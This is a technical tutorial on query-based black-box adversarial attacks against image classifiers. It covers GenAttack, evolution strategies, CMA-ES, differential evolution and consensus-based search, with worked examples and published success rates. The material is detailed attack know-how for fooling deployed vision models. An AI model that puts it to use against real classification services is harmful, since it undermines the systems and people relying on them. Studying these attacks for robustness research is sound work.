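
GenAttack, the genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, is a targeted attack. Its basic form searches over one number per coordinate, ranks candidates by the log-odds of the target class, and keeps every change within an L∞ limit.

### The algorithm

The attacker gives the paper's algorithm the image x, the target class t, the limit ε and four settings: the population size N, the temperature τ, the mutation probability ρ and the mutation range α.

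1. Draw N perturbations, with every coordinate uniform between −ε and +ε.
2. Query the model on each candidate and compute its fitness F.
3. Take the candidate with the highest fitness, called the elite. If the model assigns it to class t, return it and stop.
4. Copy the elite unchanged into the next generation.
5. Give each candidate i the selection probability Pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/τ).
6. For each of the N − 1 remaining places, draw two parents independently with these probabilities.
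7. Build a child by taking each coordinate from parent 1 with probability p and from parent 2 otherwise.
8. Mutate the child: with probability ρ, add to each coordinate a random number between −αε and +αε.
9. Clip every coordinate of the child's perturbation to the range from −ε to +ε.
10. Adjust ρ and α if the search has stalled, and return to step 2.

Because of step 4, the best fitness never falls from one generation to the next, as long as the model gives the same scores each time. In step 6, both draws can pick the same candidate. Crossover then has no effect, and the child is a mutated copy of that candidate.

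### One generation by hand

Suppose ε = 0.05, α = 1 and τ = 1, and the population has three candidates with four coordinates each. No candidate has reached the target class yet.

| Candidate | Perturbation | Target score | Fitness | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.01, −0.03, 0.02, −0.04) | 0.01 | −4.60 | 12.1% |
| B | (−0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.02 | −3.89 | 24.5% |
| C | (0.04, −0.01, −0.05, 0.02) | 0.05 | −2.94 | 63.3% |

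C's fitness, for example, is log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. At τ = 1 the exponential cancels the logarithm, so each selection probability is proportional to the odds f_t/(1 − f_t). The odds are 0.0101, 0.0204 and 0.0526, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column.

C is the elite and survives unchanged. Suppose the attacker draws C and B as the parents of the first child. The probability p of taking a coordinate from C is C's share of their combined selection probability, 0.633/(0.633 + 0.245) = 0.72. For each coordinate, the attacker draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes C's value if the number is below 0.72 and B's otherwise. The draws 0.31, 0.88, 0.15 and 0.56 select C, B, C and C, which gives the child (0.04, 0.04, −0.05, 0.02).

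Mutation happens to pick only the first coordinate and adds 0.03, raising it to 0.07. Clipping brings it back to 0.05, so the finished child is (0.05, 0.04, −0.05, 0.02). The attacker makes a second child in the same way and queries the model on both. The attacker doesn't query the model on C again, because its score is already known.

### What the temperature does

When fitness is the log-odds, a candidate's selection probability is proportional to its odds raised to the power 1/τ, so lowering τ magnifies the differences between candidates. C's odds are about 2.6 times B's, so the attacker is about 2.6 times as likely to draw C as B at τ = 1, and about 13,000 times as likely at τ = 0.1.

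| τ | A | B | C | Both parents are the same candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 24.5% | 63.3% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 91% |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

At τ = 0.1, nearly every child of this population is a mutated copy of C, so the genetic algorithm has turned into a hill climb. It keeps the best point, tries a few random changes to it, and moves if one of them is better.

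The effect of the temperature τ depends on how far apart the fitness values are. If two candidates differ by only 0.05 in log-odds, τ = 0.1 makes the better one just 1.6 times as likely to be drawn, and both contribute to the next generation. Gains on large images can be that small. If the target starts with a score of 0.00001, its log-odds start at −11.5, and an attack that brings them near zero in 2,000 generations raises them by about 0.006 per generation. Harmful mutations may still create much wider gaps between candidates. Alzantot and colleagues do not report the spread of fitness in their populations or the temperature they used.

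### The printed crossover weight

The paper defines the weight in step 7 by the parents' fitness values:

> p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

This formula works for positive numbers, but log-odds are negative until the target's score passes 1/2. If parent 1 has a fitness of −2 and parent 2 has a fitness of −6, parent 1 is better but gets a weight of only −2/−8 = 0.25, so the child takes, on average, three quarters of its coordinates from the worse parent. In the worked example, C's weight would be 0.43 instead of 0.72, and the fourth draw, 0.56, would select B's value.

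If the two fitness values have different signs, the result may not be a valid probability. For example, values of 1 and −3 give a weight of −0.5, and values of 3 and −1 give 1.5. This doesn't happen in an ordinary run, because the log-odds are positive only when the target has more than half the total score, and by then the attack has stopped. It can happen against a randomised defence, where a candidate with positive average fitness must still get the target label three times in a row.

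The code that Alzantot and colleagues released uses a different formula, the one in the worked example:

> p = P₁ / (P₁ + P₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(F₁ − F₂)/τ))

This weight always lies between 0 and 1 and favours the better parent. For fitness values of −2 and −6 at τ = 1, it gives the better parent 0.98. It depends only on the difference between the two values. The printed formula is therefore probably a mistake in the write-up, and anyone who implements the attack from the paper alone will build a search that works against its own selection step.

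Under the code's formula, a low temperature also suppresses crossover in two ways. The two draws usually pick the same parent, and when they pick different parents, the child takes almost every coordinate from the better one.

### Other differences between the paper and the code

The code departs from the printed algorithm in several further places.

| Step | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
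| Starting noise | Every coordinate | A random share of coordinates, equal to the set mutation rate |
| L∞ limit | Clips the stored child | Clips only the image sent to the model |
| Stopping test | Checks the fittest candidate | Checks every candidate |
| Stalled search | 100 generations without better fitness | 100 or 300 generations without a better margin |

Clipping only the image sent to the model is the query-only enforcement described earlier, so stored values can drift past the limit.

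The stopping rules can give different results because the candidate with the highest target score may not be classified as the target. Suppose the elite gives the target 0.40 and another class 0.45, while a second candidate gives the target 0.35 and no other class more than 0.30. The second candidate has already succeeded, so the code stops, but the printed algorithm continues.

The code counts N − 1 queries per generation, plus one overall, because the elite's score is already known. For simplicity, it still runs the model on all N candidates, so the reported count is what an attacker who stored the score would need. Reusing the score would not be valid against a randomised defence, where it may have been good only by chance.

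This code, with these settings, may not have produced the published figures. For CIFAR-10, the paper gives a population of six and α = 1.0, but Alzantot's command for the same experiment, in the code's instructions, uses a population of four, α = 0.25 and τ = 0.1.

Huawei's *Genetic-Attack* (2019), a version of the attack in the company's MindArmour library, also weights crossover by selection probabilities, but its fitness is the target's score minus the sum of the others. The three candidates in the worked example then have fitness values of −0.98, −0.96 and −0.90. Because a temperature's effect depends on the scale of the fitness values it divides, the library's default of 0.3 makes selection nearly random here, with probabilities of 30%, 32% and 39%. With log-odds as the fitness, the same temperature would give C a selection probability of 96%.

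The same implementation does not enforce its L∞ limit after the first generation. It adds mutations to the stored perturbation and then clips only to the valid pixel range. With the default settings, a coordinate that starts at the limit of 0.15 and increases by 0.03 in each of two mutations reaches 0.21. A success rate from this version could include images outside the stated limit, so an evaluator should measure the norm of each returned image independently.

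### Population size, mutation and resolution

Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six after measuring the generations and queries needed on 20 images. A larger population needed fewer generations, but each extra member requires one more query per generation. Doubling the population therefore reduces the total number of queries only if it cuts the number of generations by more than about half.

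Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different genetic algorithm on CIFAR-10, using an L∞ limit of 8/255. When they raised the population from 15 to 45, the average number of generations in successful attacks fell by 35%, from 488 to 316. The average number of queries over all attacks rose by 68%, from 9,122 to 15,286. The success rate also rose, from 76.7% to 96.7%, but they capped attacks at 1,000 generations regardless of population size. Attacks with the larger population could therefore use three times as many queries before failing, which may explain some or all of the gain.

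On ImageNet, GenAttack adds two refinements. The first changes the mutation settings as the search goes on. If n is the number of times the elite has gone 100 generations without improving, then:

> ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ)
>
> α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ)

At first, mutation changes half of each child's coordinates by up to 0.4ε. Large random changes help while the perturbation is little better than noise, but later they undo more progress than they make. After one stall, the probability ρ falls to 0.45 and α falls to 0.36. It takes 16 stalls, or at least 1,600 generations, for ρ to reach its floor, and 10 stalls for α to reach its own. Alzantot and colleagues report that this schedule needed fewer queries than any fixed mutation rate they tried.

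The second refinement searches over 96 × 96 colour noise and enlarges it to 299 × 299 by bilinear interpolation, which cuts the number of variables from 268,203 to 27,648. A population of six also covers the space more effectively, because each mutation changes a patch of neighbouring pixels.

### Results in 2018

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on images that the models classified correctly, with a randomly chosen target class for each. They allowed 100,000 queries per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000,000 on ImageNet. The medians cover only successful attacks.

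| Model | L∞ limit | Images | Attack | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 99.5% accurate | 0.30 | 1,000 | GenAttack | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 80% accurate | 0.05 | 1,000 | GenAttack | 96.5% | 804 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 100 | GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 100 | Without the two refinements | 100% | 97,493 |
| Inception-v3 with ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 100 | GenAttack | 95% | 21,966 |
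| Inception-v3 with ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 100 | Without the two refinements | 93% | 163,995 |

Under the code's counting rule, 11,081 queries correspond to 2,216 generations. The 100% success rate on Inception-v3 was measured on 100 images, so the true rate could be about 97%.

The two refinements together cut the median query count on Inception-v3 by a factor of nearly nine, but no run in this comparison used one without the other. Some of the gain may also come simply from larger mutations, which the plain version could have used too. In Alzantot's instructions, the command for the plain version mutates 0.5% of 268,203 coordinates, or about 1,340, by up to 0.0075. The refined version, after its opening generations, mutates half of 27,648 values, or about 13,800, by up to 0.02, and then enlarges the result. On the single example in the instructions, a squirrel image that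 the attack gets classified as a parking meter, the plain version needed 74,171 queries and the refined version 11,696.

The paper's main comparison is with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. It needed a median of 2,064,798 queries on CIFAR-10, more than 2,500 times as many as GenAttack, and succeeded on only 18% of the ImageNet images. However, zeroth-order optimisation is also designed to reduce the L2 norm, while GenAttack stops at the first success within its L∞ limit. Alzantot and colleagues set GenAttack's limit to the average L∞ norm of zeroth-order optimisation, which favours a method designed to use the whole cube.

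The advantage over natural evolution strategies was much smaller, at 11,081 queries to 14,737 on Inception-v3. The paper that introduced that attack had reported a median of 11,550 queries on 1,000 images with the same model and limit, which is hardly different from 11,081.

Ensemble adversarial training, the defence in the last two rows of the table, trains a model on adversarial examples made for other models. It roughly doubled GenAttack's median query count but stopped only 5 of 100 attacks. The defence had done well against attackers who make adversarial examples on a substitute model and then use them against the defended one. GenAttack searches with the defended model's own scores, so it doesn't need examples to transfer between models.

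GenAttack also succeeded on 95% of ImageNet images when the defence rounded colours to fewer levels, and on 89% when it compressed the image as a JPEG, though the L∞ limit for JPEG was 0.15 instead of 0.05. Zeroth-order optimisation succeeded on 8% and 0%, respectively. Much of the difference is due to rounding, which usually removes tiny changes to a single coordinate, so the estimated gradient is zero. GenAttack's changes are often large enough to cross to the next level.

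### Does crossover help?

Alzantot and colleagues did not test GenAttack with crossover switched off, so their results can't show how much it contributes. A linear approximation of F gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a child takes each coordinate from parent a or parent b with equal chance, and let g be the gradient. The child's expected fitness is the average of its parents' fitness values, and the typical deviation from that average is:

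> ½ √(Σ gᵢ²(aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

Crossover thus behaves like a random step whose size depends on how different the parents are. For two parents from the uniform starting noise, the step is about 0.41ε‖g‖₂. Mutation with the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, ρ = 0.05 and α = 1, has a typical effect of √(0.05/3) ε‖g‖₂, or about 0.13ε‖g‖₂, so crossover makes the larger steps at the start. Once the candidates descend from the same elite, they differ only where recent mutations changed them, and the crossover step shrinks to about 0.09ε‖g‖₂. Crossover can still combine two useful mutations in one child, but the child starts from the average of its parents rather than from the better one.

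If Kim and colleagues are right that swapping coordinates breaks up successful patterns, crossover does worse than this estimate suggests. Their attack, MoCo-EA, instead takes children from a curve between the parents. The curve's control point starts at the parents' average, and five gradient steps move it to raise the model's loss at three points along the curve. The best point found on each half of the curve then becomes a child.

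They compared this with a genetic algorithm that swaps coordinates but is otherwise the same, with a population of 30. The CIFAR-10 model was a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet model was a vision transformer, ViT-Base/16. All attacks were untargeted. The query figures are averages over all attempts, including failures, and count only forward passes, in which the model computes its scores.

| Data and limit | Coordinate swap: success, queries | Curve: success, queries |
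|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.3%, 12,329 | 100%, 628 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 6.7%, 28,052 | 100%, 513 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 83.3%, 16,446 | 100%, 375 |
| ImageNet, L2 2 | 13.3%, 26,103 | 100%, 375 |

The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 30 images, so 6.7% would be two successes.

MoCo-EA uses the model's gradients, which an attacker with only score access can't compute, so the table does not show a gain for black-box attacks. One generation of MoCo-EA takes 345 forward passes and the equivalent of 225 backward passes. The backward passes compute the gradient, and the query column leaves them out. The coordinate-swapping algorithm takes 30 forward passes and no backward passes. Kim and colleagues note that a standard gradient attack of 40 steps needs about 40 of each. Five gradient steps from the parents' average are a short gradient attack, and the comparison can't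 separate their effect from that of the curve.

The argument about broken patterns is also limited to parents that already fool the model. GenAttack's released code stops as soon as any candidate succeeds, so it only combines parents that have failed. Comparing whole algorithms does not show whether coordinate swaps damage half-formed patterns in the same way.

Two other results from Kim and colleagues are more relevant to an attacker without gradients. They checked straight lines between pairs of successful perturbations of the same ImageNet image, and under both L∞ and L2 limits every point they tested still fooled the model. For a single image, a weighted average of two perturbations therefore preserved success as well as the optimised curve did. The curve made a difference when one perturbation had to work on two images. But a gradient attack had produced the endpoint perturbations, which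 may lie deeper inside the misclassified region than any a score-based search would find.

The second result comes from a CIFAR-10 model that rounds each input value to the nearest multiple of 0.2, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. MoCo-EA fooled the model on 53.8% of 7,510 images, compared with 13.5% for a standard gradient attack. Where the gradient is zero, the control point stays at the parents' average and the curve is a straight line, so most of this success must have come from selection, mutation and the blending of parents. Blending may therefore be worth trying in a score-based attack. Kim and colleagues did not run the coordinate-swapping algorithm on this model, so it is unknown whether blending did better than swapping would have. A direct test would compare both methods and a third without crossover, using the same mutations and query limit for all three.

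### Adapting the algorithm to L2

Alzantot and colleagues define the problem for both L2 and L∞ but give the algorithm only for L∞. An L2 version can keep the same fitness function, selection and stopping test, which do not involve the norm, but it needs different starting noise, mutation and clipping.

For the starting noise, the attacker draws each coordinate from a normal distribution and scales the vector to an L2 norm of ε. After mutation, the attacker rescales any child whose norm exceeds ε. The elite needs no rescaling. Rescaling after mutation also corrects any excess from crossover, so one projection per child is enough.

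Mutation takes more care, because GenAttack ties the change to each coordinate to ε. Under L∞ that is reasonable, since ε is the limit for one coordinate. Under L2, ε is the limit for all of them together. If each coordinate mutates with probability ρ by a uniform amount between −r and +r, the mutation's typical L2 norm is:

> r √(ρd/3)

For a CIFAR-10 image with ρ = 0.05, this is about 7.2r. Keeping GenAttack's α = 1 with an L2 limit of 0.5 would set r to 0.5 and give the mutation a norm of 3.6, about seven times the budget. Rescaling would then leave the parent's pattern at only 14% of its strength, and the child would be mostly fresh noise. To make the mutation a fraction β of the budget, the attacker can set:

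> r = βε √(3/(ρd))

With β = 0.2, r is 0.014 and the mutation's norm is 0.1. The parent's pattern then keeps about 98% of its strength. When the search stalls, the attacker can lower β instead of adjusting ρ and α separately.

The same mistake may explain the poor L2 results of the coordinate-swapping algorithm in Kim and colleagues' comparison. They describe its mutation as normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.02ε. If that applies to each coordinate under every norm, the noise is harmless under L∞, where it is 2% of the limit, but too large under L2. Its L2 norm would be 0.55 on CIFAR-10, where the limit is 0.5, and about 15.5 on ImageNet, where the limit is 2. Rescaling to the ImageNet limit would leave the parent's pattern at 13% of its strength. Only a fifth of the children mutate, and the rest can only recombine what the population already holds. The few L2 successes took about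 25 generations on average, out of a permitted 1,000, as one would expect if the search soon stops making progress. The success rates of 6.7% and 13.3% are therefore weak evidence against coordinate swaps under L2.

Low-resolution noise also works under L2, provided the attacker measures the norm after enlargement. Bilinear interpolation is linear, so scaling the small grid scales the enlarged noise by the same factor. The attacker can enlarge a child, compute its norm at full size, and, if the norm exceeds ε, multiply the small grid by ε divided by that norm. This keeps the population on the small grid and within the limit, and the attacker clips the perturbed image to the pixel range just before each query.

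## Evolution strategies, differential evolution and consensus-based search

In GenAttack, the population is a set of competing solutions. Any candidate could become the final perturbation, and the fitter ones breed. A population can also serve as a sample from a probability distribution. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) describes methods that keep this distribution from one round to the next instead of a set of points. The attacker draws candidates from the distribution, queries the model on each, uses the scores to update the distribution, and discards the candidates. No individual candidate has to be good, because the attacker only uses the sample as a whole to estimate which direction increases the fitness F.

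Natural evolution strategies and covariance matrix adaptation (CMA) use the population as a sample. Differential evolution keeps competing solutions. Consensus-based optimisation also keeps its candidates but moves them all according to a shared average.

### Natural evolution strategies

The version that Ilyas and colleagues brought to adversarial attacks draws its candidates from a normal distribution centred on the current perturbation δ. Each candidate is δ + σξ, where σ sets the spread and ξ is a vector of independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The search tries to raise the average fitness of the cloud:

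> J(δ) = E[F(δ + σξ)]

To find the gradient of J, write z = δ + σξ. The probability density of z is proportional to exp(−‖z − δ‖²/2σ²), and its derivative with respect to δ is the density itself times (z − δ)/σ². Moving the derivative inside the average gives:

> ∇J(δ) = E[F(z)(z − δ)/σ²] = (1/σ) E[F(δ + σξ) ξ]

The right-hand side contains fitness values but no derivatives of the model, so the attacker can estimate it from N queries by averaging F(δ + σξ)ξ/σ over the sample.

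A first-order expansion shows why this approximates the gradient g of F itself. For small σ, F(δ + σξ) ≈ F(δ) + σ g·ξ, so:

> (1/σ) E[F(δ + σξ) ξ] ≈ (F(δ)/σ) E[ξ] + E[(g·ξ) ξ] = 0 + g

The first term vanishes because ξ averages to zero. The second equals g because the coordinates of ξ are independent and have variance 1.

In a finite sample, the first term does not vanish. With F(δ) = −0.5, σ = 0.001 and N = 50, it adds noise of about 500/√50, or 71, to every coordinate, which would swamp any plausible gradient. Ilyas and colleagues therefore use antithetic sampling, which queries the model on both δ + σξ and δ − σξ:

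> ĝ = (1/σN) Σ [F(δ + σξᵢ) − F(δ − σξᵢ)] ξᵢ, summing over N/2 pairs

The constant F(δ) cancels within each pair. The attacker then takes a step and projects the result:

> δ ← Π(δ + η · sign(ĝ))

Here Π is projection onto the L∞ cube and η is the step size. The attack also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous step's direction into the next. On Inception-v3, Ilyas and colleagues set σ = 0.001, N = 50, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, so five steps in the same direction take a coordinate from zero to its limit. Their median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 steps.

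For an L2 limit, the attacker can replace sign(ĝ) with ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂ and rescale δ when it leaves the ball. Roith and colleagues found that this normalisation worked better than the sign in all their experiments, including those with an L∞ limit.

Projection applies only to the centre, so a candidate drawn around a centre at the limit can slightly exceed that limit. This is harmless if the attacker tests for success at the centre. Roith and colleagues use one extra query per step for that test, for a total of 51 queries per step when N = 50.

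A larger spread σ blurs F over a wider region, while a smaller one makes the differences between scores harder to detect. A spread of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step. If a service accepted only ordinary image files, rounding would erase the change to about 95% of the coordinates in the first round.

The word "natural" refers to the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the parameters. Wierstra and colleagues need it because their general method also learns the spread, σ. With the plain gradient, the steps grow as σ shrinks, so the search cannot settle on an optimum. Roith and colleagues point out that Ilyas and colleagues used the plain gradient. When σ is fixed, this changes only the effective step size, because the natural gradient is the plain gradient times σ².

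### How good the gradient estimate is

The estimate is the true gradient plus sampling noise. With N independent directions, the noise is about √(d/N) times as long as the gradient, so the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is again about √(N/d). Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) prove in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* that the average squared cosine is exactly N/d when the directions are perpendicular and the attacker can measure the slope along each one.

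For N = 50, this gives a cosine of about 0.13 on a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 0.018 on a 224 × 224 image (d = 150,528). Antithetic sampling gets only 25 directions from 50 queries, which lowers the cosines to about 0.09 and 0.013. At these lower values, if the gradient's components are normally distributed, the sign step moves about 53% of the coordinates in the right direction on the small image and 50.4% on the large one. The search still makes progress because the random errors tend to cancel over many steps, while the small bias towards the gradient adds up.

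The same scaling holds for an attacker who sees only labels. *QEBA* (2020) is an attack that works at the boundary between two predicted classes. With N perpendicular directions and very small sampling steps, its expected cosine is between 0.64√(N/d) and √(N/d).

A larger sample gives a better direction but uses more queries per step. In the analysis by Cheng and colleagues, the number of steps needed is proportional to d/N and each step uses N queries, so their bound on total queries depends on d but not on N. The analysis assumes a smooth, convex objective with no limit on δ. A classifier's fitness function is not convex, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for an attack, but it suggests that reducing d will save more queries than tuning N.

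Reusing the previous gradient estimate can also help. Cheng and colleagues add it to the directions they test, which takes one more query. If the old estimate has a cosine of 0.1 with the current gradient, adding it to 50 new directions on the large image raises the new estimate's cosine from 0.018 to about 0.10.

### CMA

Natural evolution strategies with a fixed σ sample equally in all directions, whereas CMA-ES learns which directions to take larger steps in. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes the sampling distribution with three parts: a mean m, the current best guess; a step size σ; and a d × d covariance matrix C, which determines the distribution's shape. One generation runs as follows.

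1. Draw candidates from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C.
2. Query the model on each and rank them by fitness.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Blend C with a matrix built from the steps that led to the best candidates and from the recent path of m.
5. Increase σ if the recent path is longer than random selection would produce, and reduce it otherwise.

Suppose there are two variables, C starts as the identity matrix, and the successful step, measured in units of σ, is (1, 1). If the new information gets a weight of 0.2, then:

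> C = 0.8 × [1 0; 0 1] + 0.2 × [1 1; 1 1] = [1 0.2; 0.2 1]

The variance is now 1.2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.8 at right angles to it. If the same step succeeds for ten generations, the variances become about 1.89 and 0.11, and nearly all new candidates change the two variables together. On an image, the two variables might be the brightness of neighbouring tiles that fool the model only when both brighten.

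The covariance matrix C has d² entries, where d is the number of variables. In 32-bit numbers, it takes about 38 megabytes for 3,072 variables and 91 gigabytes for 150,528. Sampling from the distribution also requires the matrix's square root, which Meunier and colleagues describe as catastrophically slow to compute in high dimensions. Even with 3,072 variables, C has 4.7 million distinct entries, so 10,000 queries are enough to learn only a few strong patterns.

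The diagonal version stores only the d variances, so its memory use and update time grow in proportion to d. It can learn that one tile needs larger steps than another, but not that two tiles should change together. In the example, the step (1, 1) would leave both variances unchanged at 1.

CMA uses only the ranking of the candidates, not their fitness values. Its main settings are the number of candidates, the starting step size and the learning rates. Meunier and colleagues kept the software's defaults. They enforced the L∞ limit with δ = ε · tanh(s), so CMA can search over unconstrained s without a projection step.

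That formula places the corners of the cube at infinity, so the search must move far in s to reach full strength. Meunier and colleagues argue that this favours methods that quickly increase their step size, as CMA does, or that sometimes make very large jumps. They tested the second idea with a search that keeps a single candidate. It doubles its step size after a success and divides it by 2^(1/4) after a failure, which keeps the step size steady when one try in five succeeds. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 30 tiles, this search succeeded on 87.6% of images with normal noise and on 95.2% with Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces very large jumps.

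### Differential evolution

Differential evolution, which Wierstra and colleagues credit to Storn and Price (1997), takes its step sizes from the population itself. To make a new candidate, the attacker picks three members a, b and c at random and computes:

> v = a + F(b − c)

In this formula, F is the method's traditional symbol for a scale factor, often 0.5, and has nothing to do with fitness. For example:

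> a = (0.03, −0.02, 0.04), b = (0.05, 0.01, −0.01), c = (−0.01, 0.03, −0.03)
>
> b − c = (0.06, −0.02, 0.02)
>
> v = a + 0.5(b − c) = (0.06, −0.03, 0.05)

Clipping v to an L∞ limit of 0.05 gives (0.05, −0.03, 0.05). All three parents meet an L2 limit of 0.06, but v has an L2 norm of 0.084, so rescaling it to the limit gives (0.043, −0.022, 0.036). Many versions then cross v with an existing member of the population, taking each coordinate from v with a set probability. The attacker projects the child before querying the model, and the child replaces that member if it is at least as fit. The attacker sets the population size, the scale factor and the crossover probability.

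The differences b − c shrink as the candidates converge, so the method needs no separate rule for the step size. But it can end up searching only a small part of the space. The weights on a, b and c in the formula for v add up to 1, so without crossover or clipping, every child stays in the affine subspace spanned by the starting candidates. With fifty candidates, this subspace has at most 49 dimensions. On a 224 × 224 image, a random subspace of that size contains about 0.03% of the gradient's squared length. Natural evolution strategies also test few directions at a time, but they draw new ones at every step.

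This may help to explain why differential evolution suits the one-pixel attack, which needs only five variables, better than whole-image noise. When Roith and colleagues re-ran the one-pixel attack on AlexNet, differential evolution succeeded on 15.4% of images and natural evolution strategies on 1.7%. With a spread of 0.001, natural evolution strategies move the pixel's position by about a fifth of a pixel, which usually changes nothing. With tiled noise on Inception-v3, Meunier and colleagues found that differential evolution succeeded on 76% to 79% of images, compared with about 99% for full CMA and 38% for independent random draws. They suspect that differential evolution converges too slowly when the optimum lies at infinity in s.

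### Consensus-based optimisation

Consensus-based optimisation keeps N candidates δ₁, …, δ_N and computes a weighted mean, the consensus point:

> c = Σ wₙδₙ, with wₙ = exp(αF(δₙ)) / Σⱼ exp(αF(δⱼ))

The weights have the same form as GenAttack's selection probabilities, with α in place of 1 divided by the temperature. GenAttack uses its probabilities to draw parents, whereas these weights determine an average. If three candidates have fitness values of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.2, the weights are 28%, 31% and 41% at α = 1, and 2%, 5% and 94% at α = 10. As α grows, c approaches the fittest candidate.

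Each candidate then drifts towards c and receives random noise:

> δₙ ← Π(δₙ − h(δₙ − c) + σ√h · (δₙ − c) ⊙ ξ)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and h is the step size. The search projects every candidate after each step. Roith and colleagues use h = 1.3 and σ = 1, and adjust α during the search. If a coordinate is 0.04 in a candidate and 0.01 in c, the drift moves the candidate's value to 0.001, slightly past c, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.034. If the candidate's value is 0.012 instead, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.002. The search therefore explores most in the coordinates where the candidates differ most.

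Consensus-based search stops exploring a coordinate once all candidates have the same value there. For example, if every candidate has reached +ε in some coordinate, δₙ − c is zero there, so neither drift nor noise can change it again. Natural evolution strategies keep sampling with the same spread, so they can still reverse such a coordinate.

### Consensus hopping and the gradient

Roith and colleagues connect consensus-based optimisation to natural evolution strategies through a variant called consensus hopping. It makes two changes: every candidate jumps all the way to c, and the noise has a fixed spread σ. After the jump, the only thing left to track is c:

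> Consensus hopping: c ← c + σ Σ wₙξₙ, with wₙ proportional to exp(αF(c + σξₙ))
>
> Natural evolution strategies: δ ← δ + (ησ/N) Σ F(δ + σξₙ) ξₙ

Natural evolution strategies and consensus hopping both take a weighted sum of the same random directions. Natural evolution strategies weight the directions by fitness, while consensus hopping weights them by the exponential of fitness, scaled so that the weights sum to 1.

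For small σ, exp(αF(c + σξ)) ≈ exp(αF(c)) · (1 + ασ g·ξ). Normalizing the weights cancels the factor exp(αF(c)), and the weighted average of ξ is about ασg. Consensus hopping therefore moves c by about ασ²g. The same expansion gives ησ²g for natural evolution strategies. If the attacker sets both ασ² and ησ² to h, both methods move c by about hg, which is a step of ordinary gradient ascent.

The formal result bounds the error by a multiple of h^(3/2) when η and α are held fixed, so cutting h to a quarter halves the error relative to the step. It needs these assumptions:

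- F is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. For consensus hopping, the gradient must also be bounded.
- The sample is infinite, so that averages replace sums over N candidates.
- The step h is small, and σ² shrinks in proportion to it.

A second result shows that if F is also bounded and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the smallest gradient along the way tends to zero. For example, if step k has size k^(−0.6), the bound on its square after K steps falls as K^(−0.4). The paper states a faster rate, but the sums in its proof give this one. With a constant step, the bound never falls below a level proportional to h.

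An attack violates each of these assumptions. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks where the gradient jumps. The theorem assumes infinitely many samples, whereas an attack might use fifty in 3,072 dimensions. Roith and colleagues leave the finite case open because it requires bounds on the sampling noise. The theorem also puts no limit on the perturbation. Even where the theorem holds, a point with zero gradient may be a local optimum where the model still classifies the input correctly.

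Natural evolution strategies and consensus hopping needed almost the same number of queries on CIFAR-10, averaging 1,823 and 1,833 respectively. The code was identical except for the gradient estimate. With the experiment's settings of α = 10 and σ = 0.001, the exponent varies by only about 0.01 times the gradient's length, so the exponential is close to linear unless the gradient is very large. The agreement therefore confirms the theory where the two formulas nearly coincide, but does not show how consensus hopping behaves with a large α or σ.

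The table collects the settings and the place of projection for all five methods.

| Method | Kept between steps | Main settings | Where the limit enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies | One centre | Sample size, spread, step size | Projection of the centre |
| CMA | Mean, covariance, step size | Sample size, starting step, learning rates | tanh formula for L∞ |
| Differential evolution | All candidates | Population size, scale factor, crossover probability | Projection of each child |
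| Consensus-based optimisation | All candidates | Population size, α, step size, noise | Projection of each candidate |
| Consensus hopping | One centre | Sample size, α, spread, step size | Projection of the centre |

### Comparisons at an L∞ limit of 0.05

In the September 2026 version of their study, Roith and colleagues first ran targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-50 with 95.3% accuracy, searching over all 3,072 coordinates. Consensus-based optimisation and natural evolution strategies both reached the target on every image. Consensus-based optimisation used a mean of 494 queries and a median of 310, while natural evolution strategies used a mean of 1,823 and a median of 1,786. The better diagonal CMA run fell between them in query count.

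Part of this gap comes from the number of queries per step. Both methods had N = 50, but consensus-based optimisation re-evaluated only ten candidates at each step and computed c from those ten. Its 494 queries therefore covered about 49 steps, while natural evolution strategies used 1,823 queries for about 36 steps, at 51 queries each. The experiment does not separate the effect of the update rule from that of the batch size, and natural evolution strategies might also have needed fewer queries with ten samples per step.

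The next test ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, using low-resolution noise and at most 10,000 queries. The query figures cover only successful attacks. Roith and colleagues copied both CMA rows from Meunier and colleagues instead of running CMA themselves.

| Method | Inception-v3 failures | Inception-v3 mean, median | ResNet-50 mean, median | VGG-16 mean, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
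| Natural evolution strategies | 1.6% | 1,388, 1,072 | 1,044, 715 | 729, 154 |
| Consensus hopping | 1.6% | 1,390, 1,123 | 1,044, 715 | 730, 154 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 1.5% | 417, 120 | 250, 70 | 140, 10 |
| Diagonal CMA (copied) | 2.8% | 533, 189 | 263, 95 | 174, 55 |
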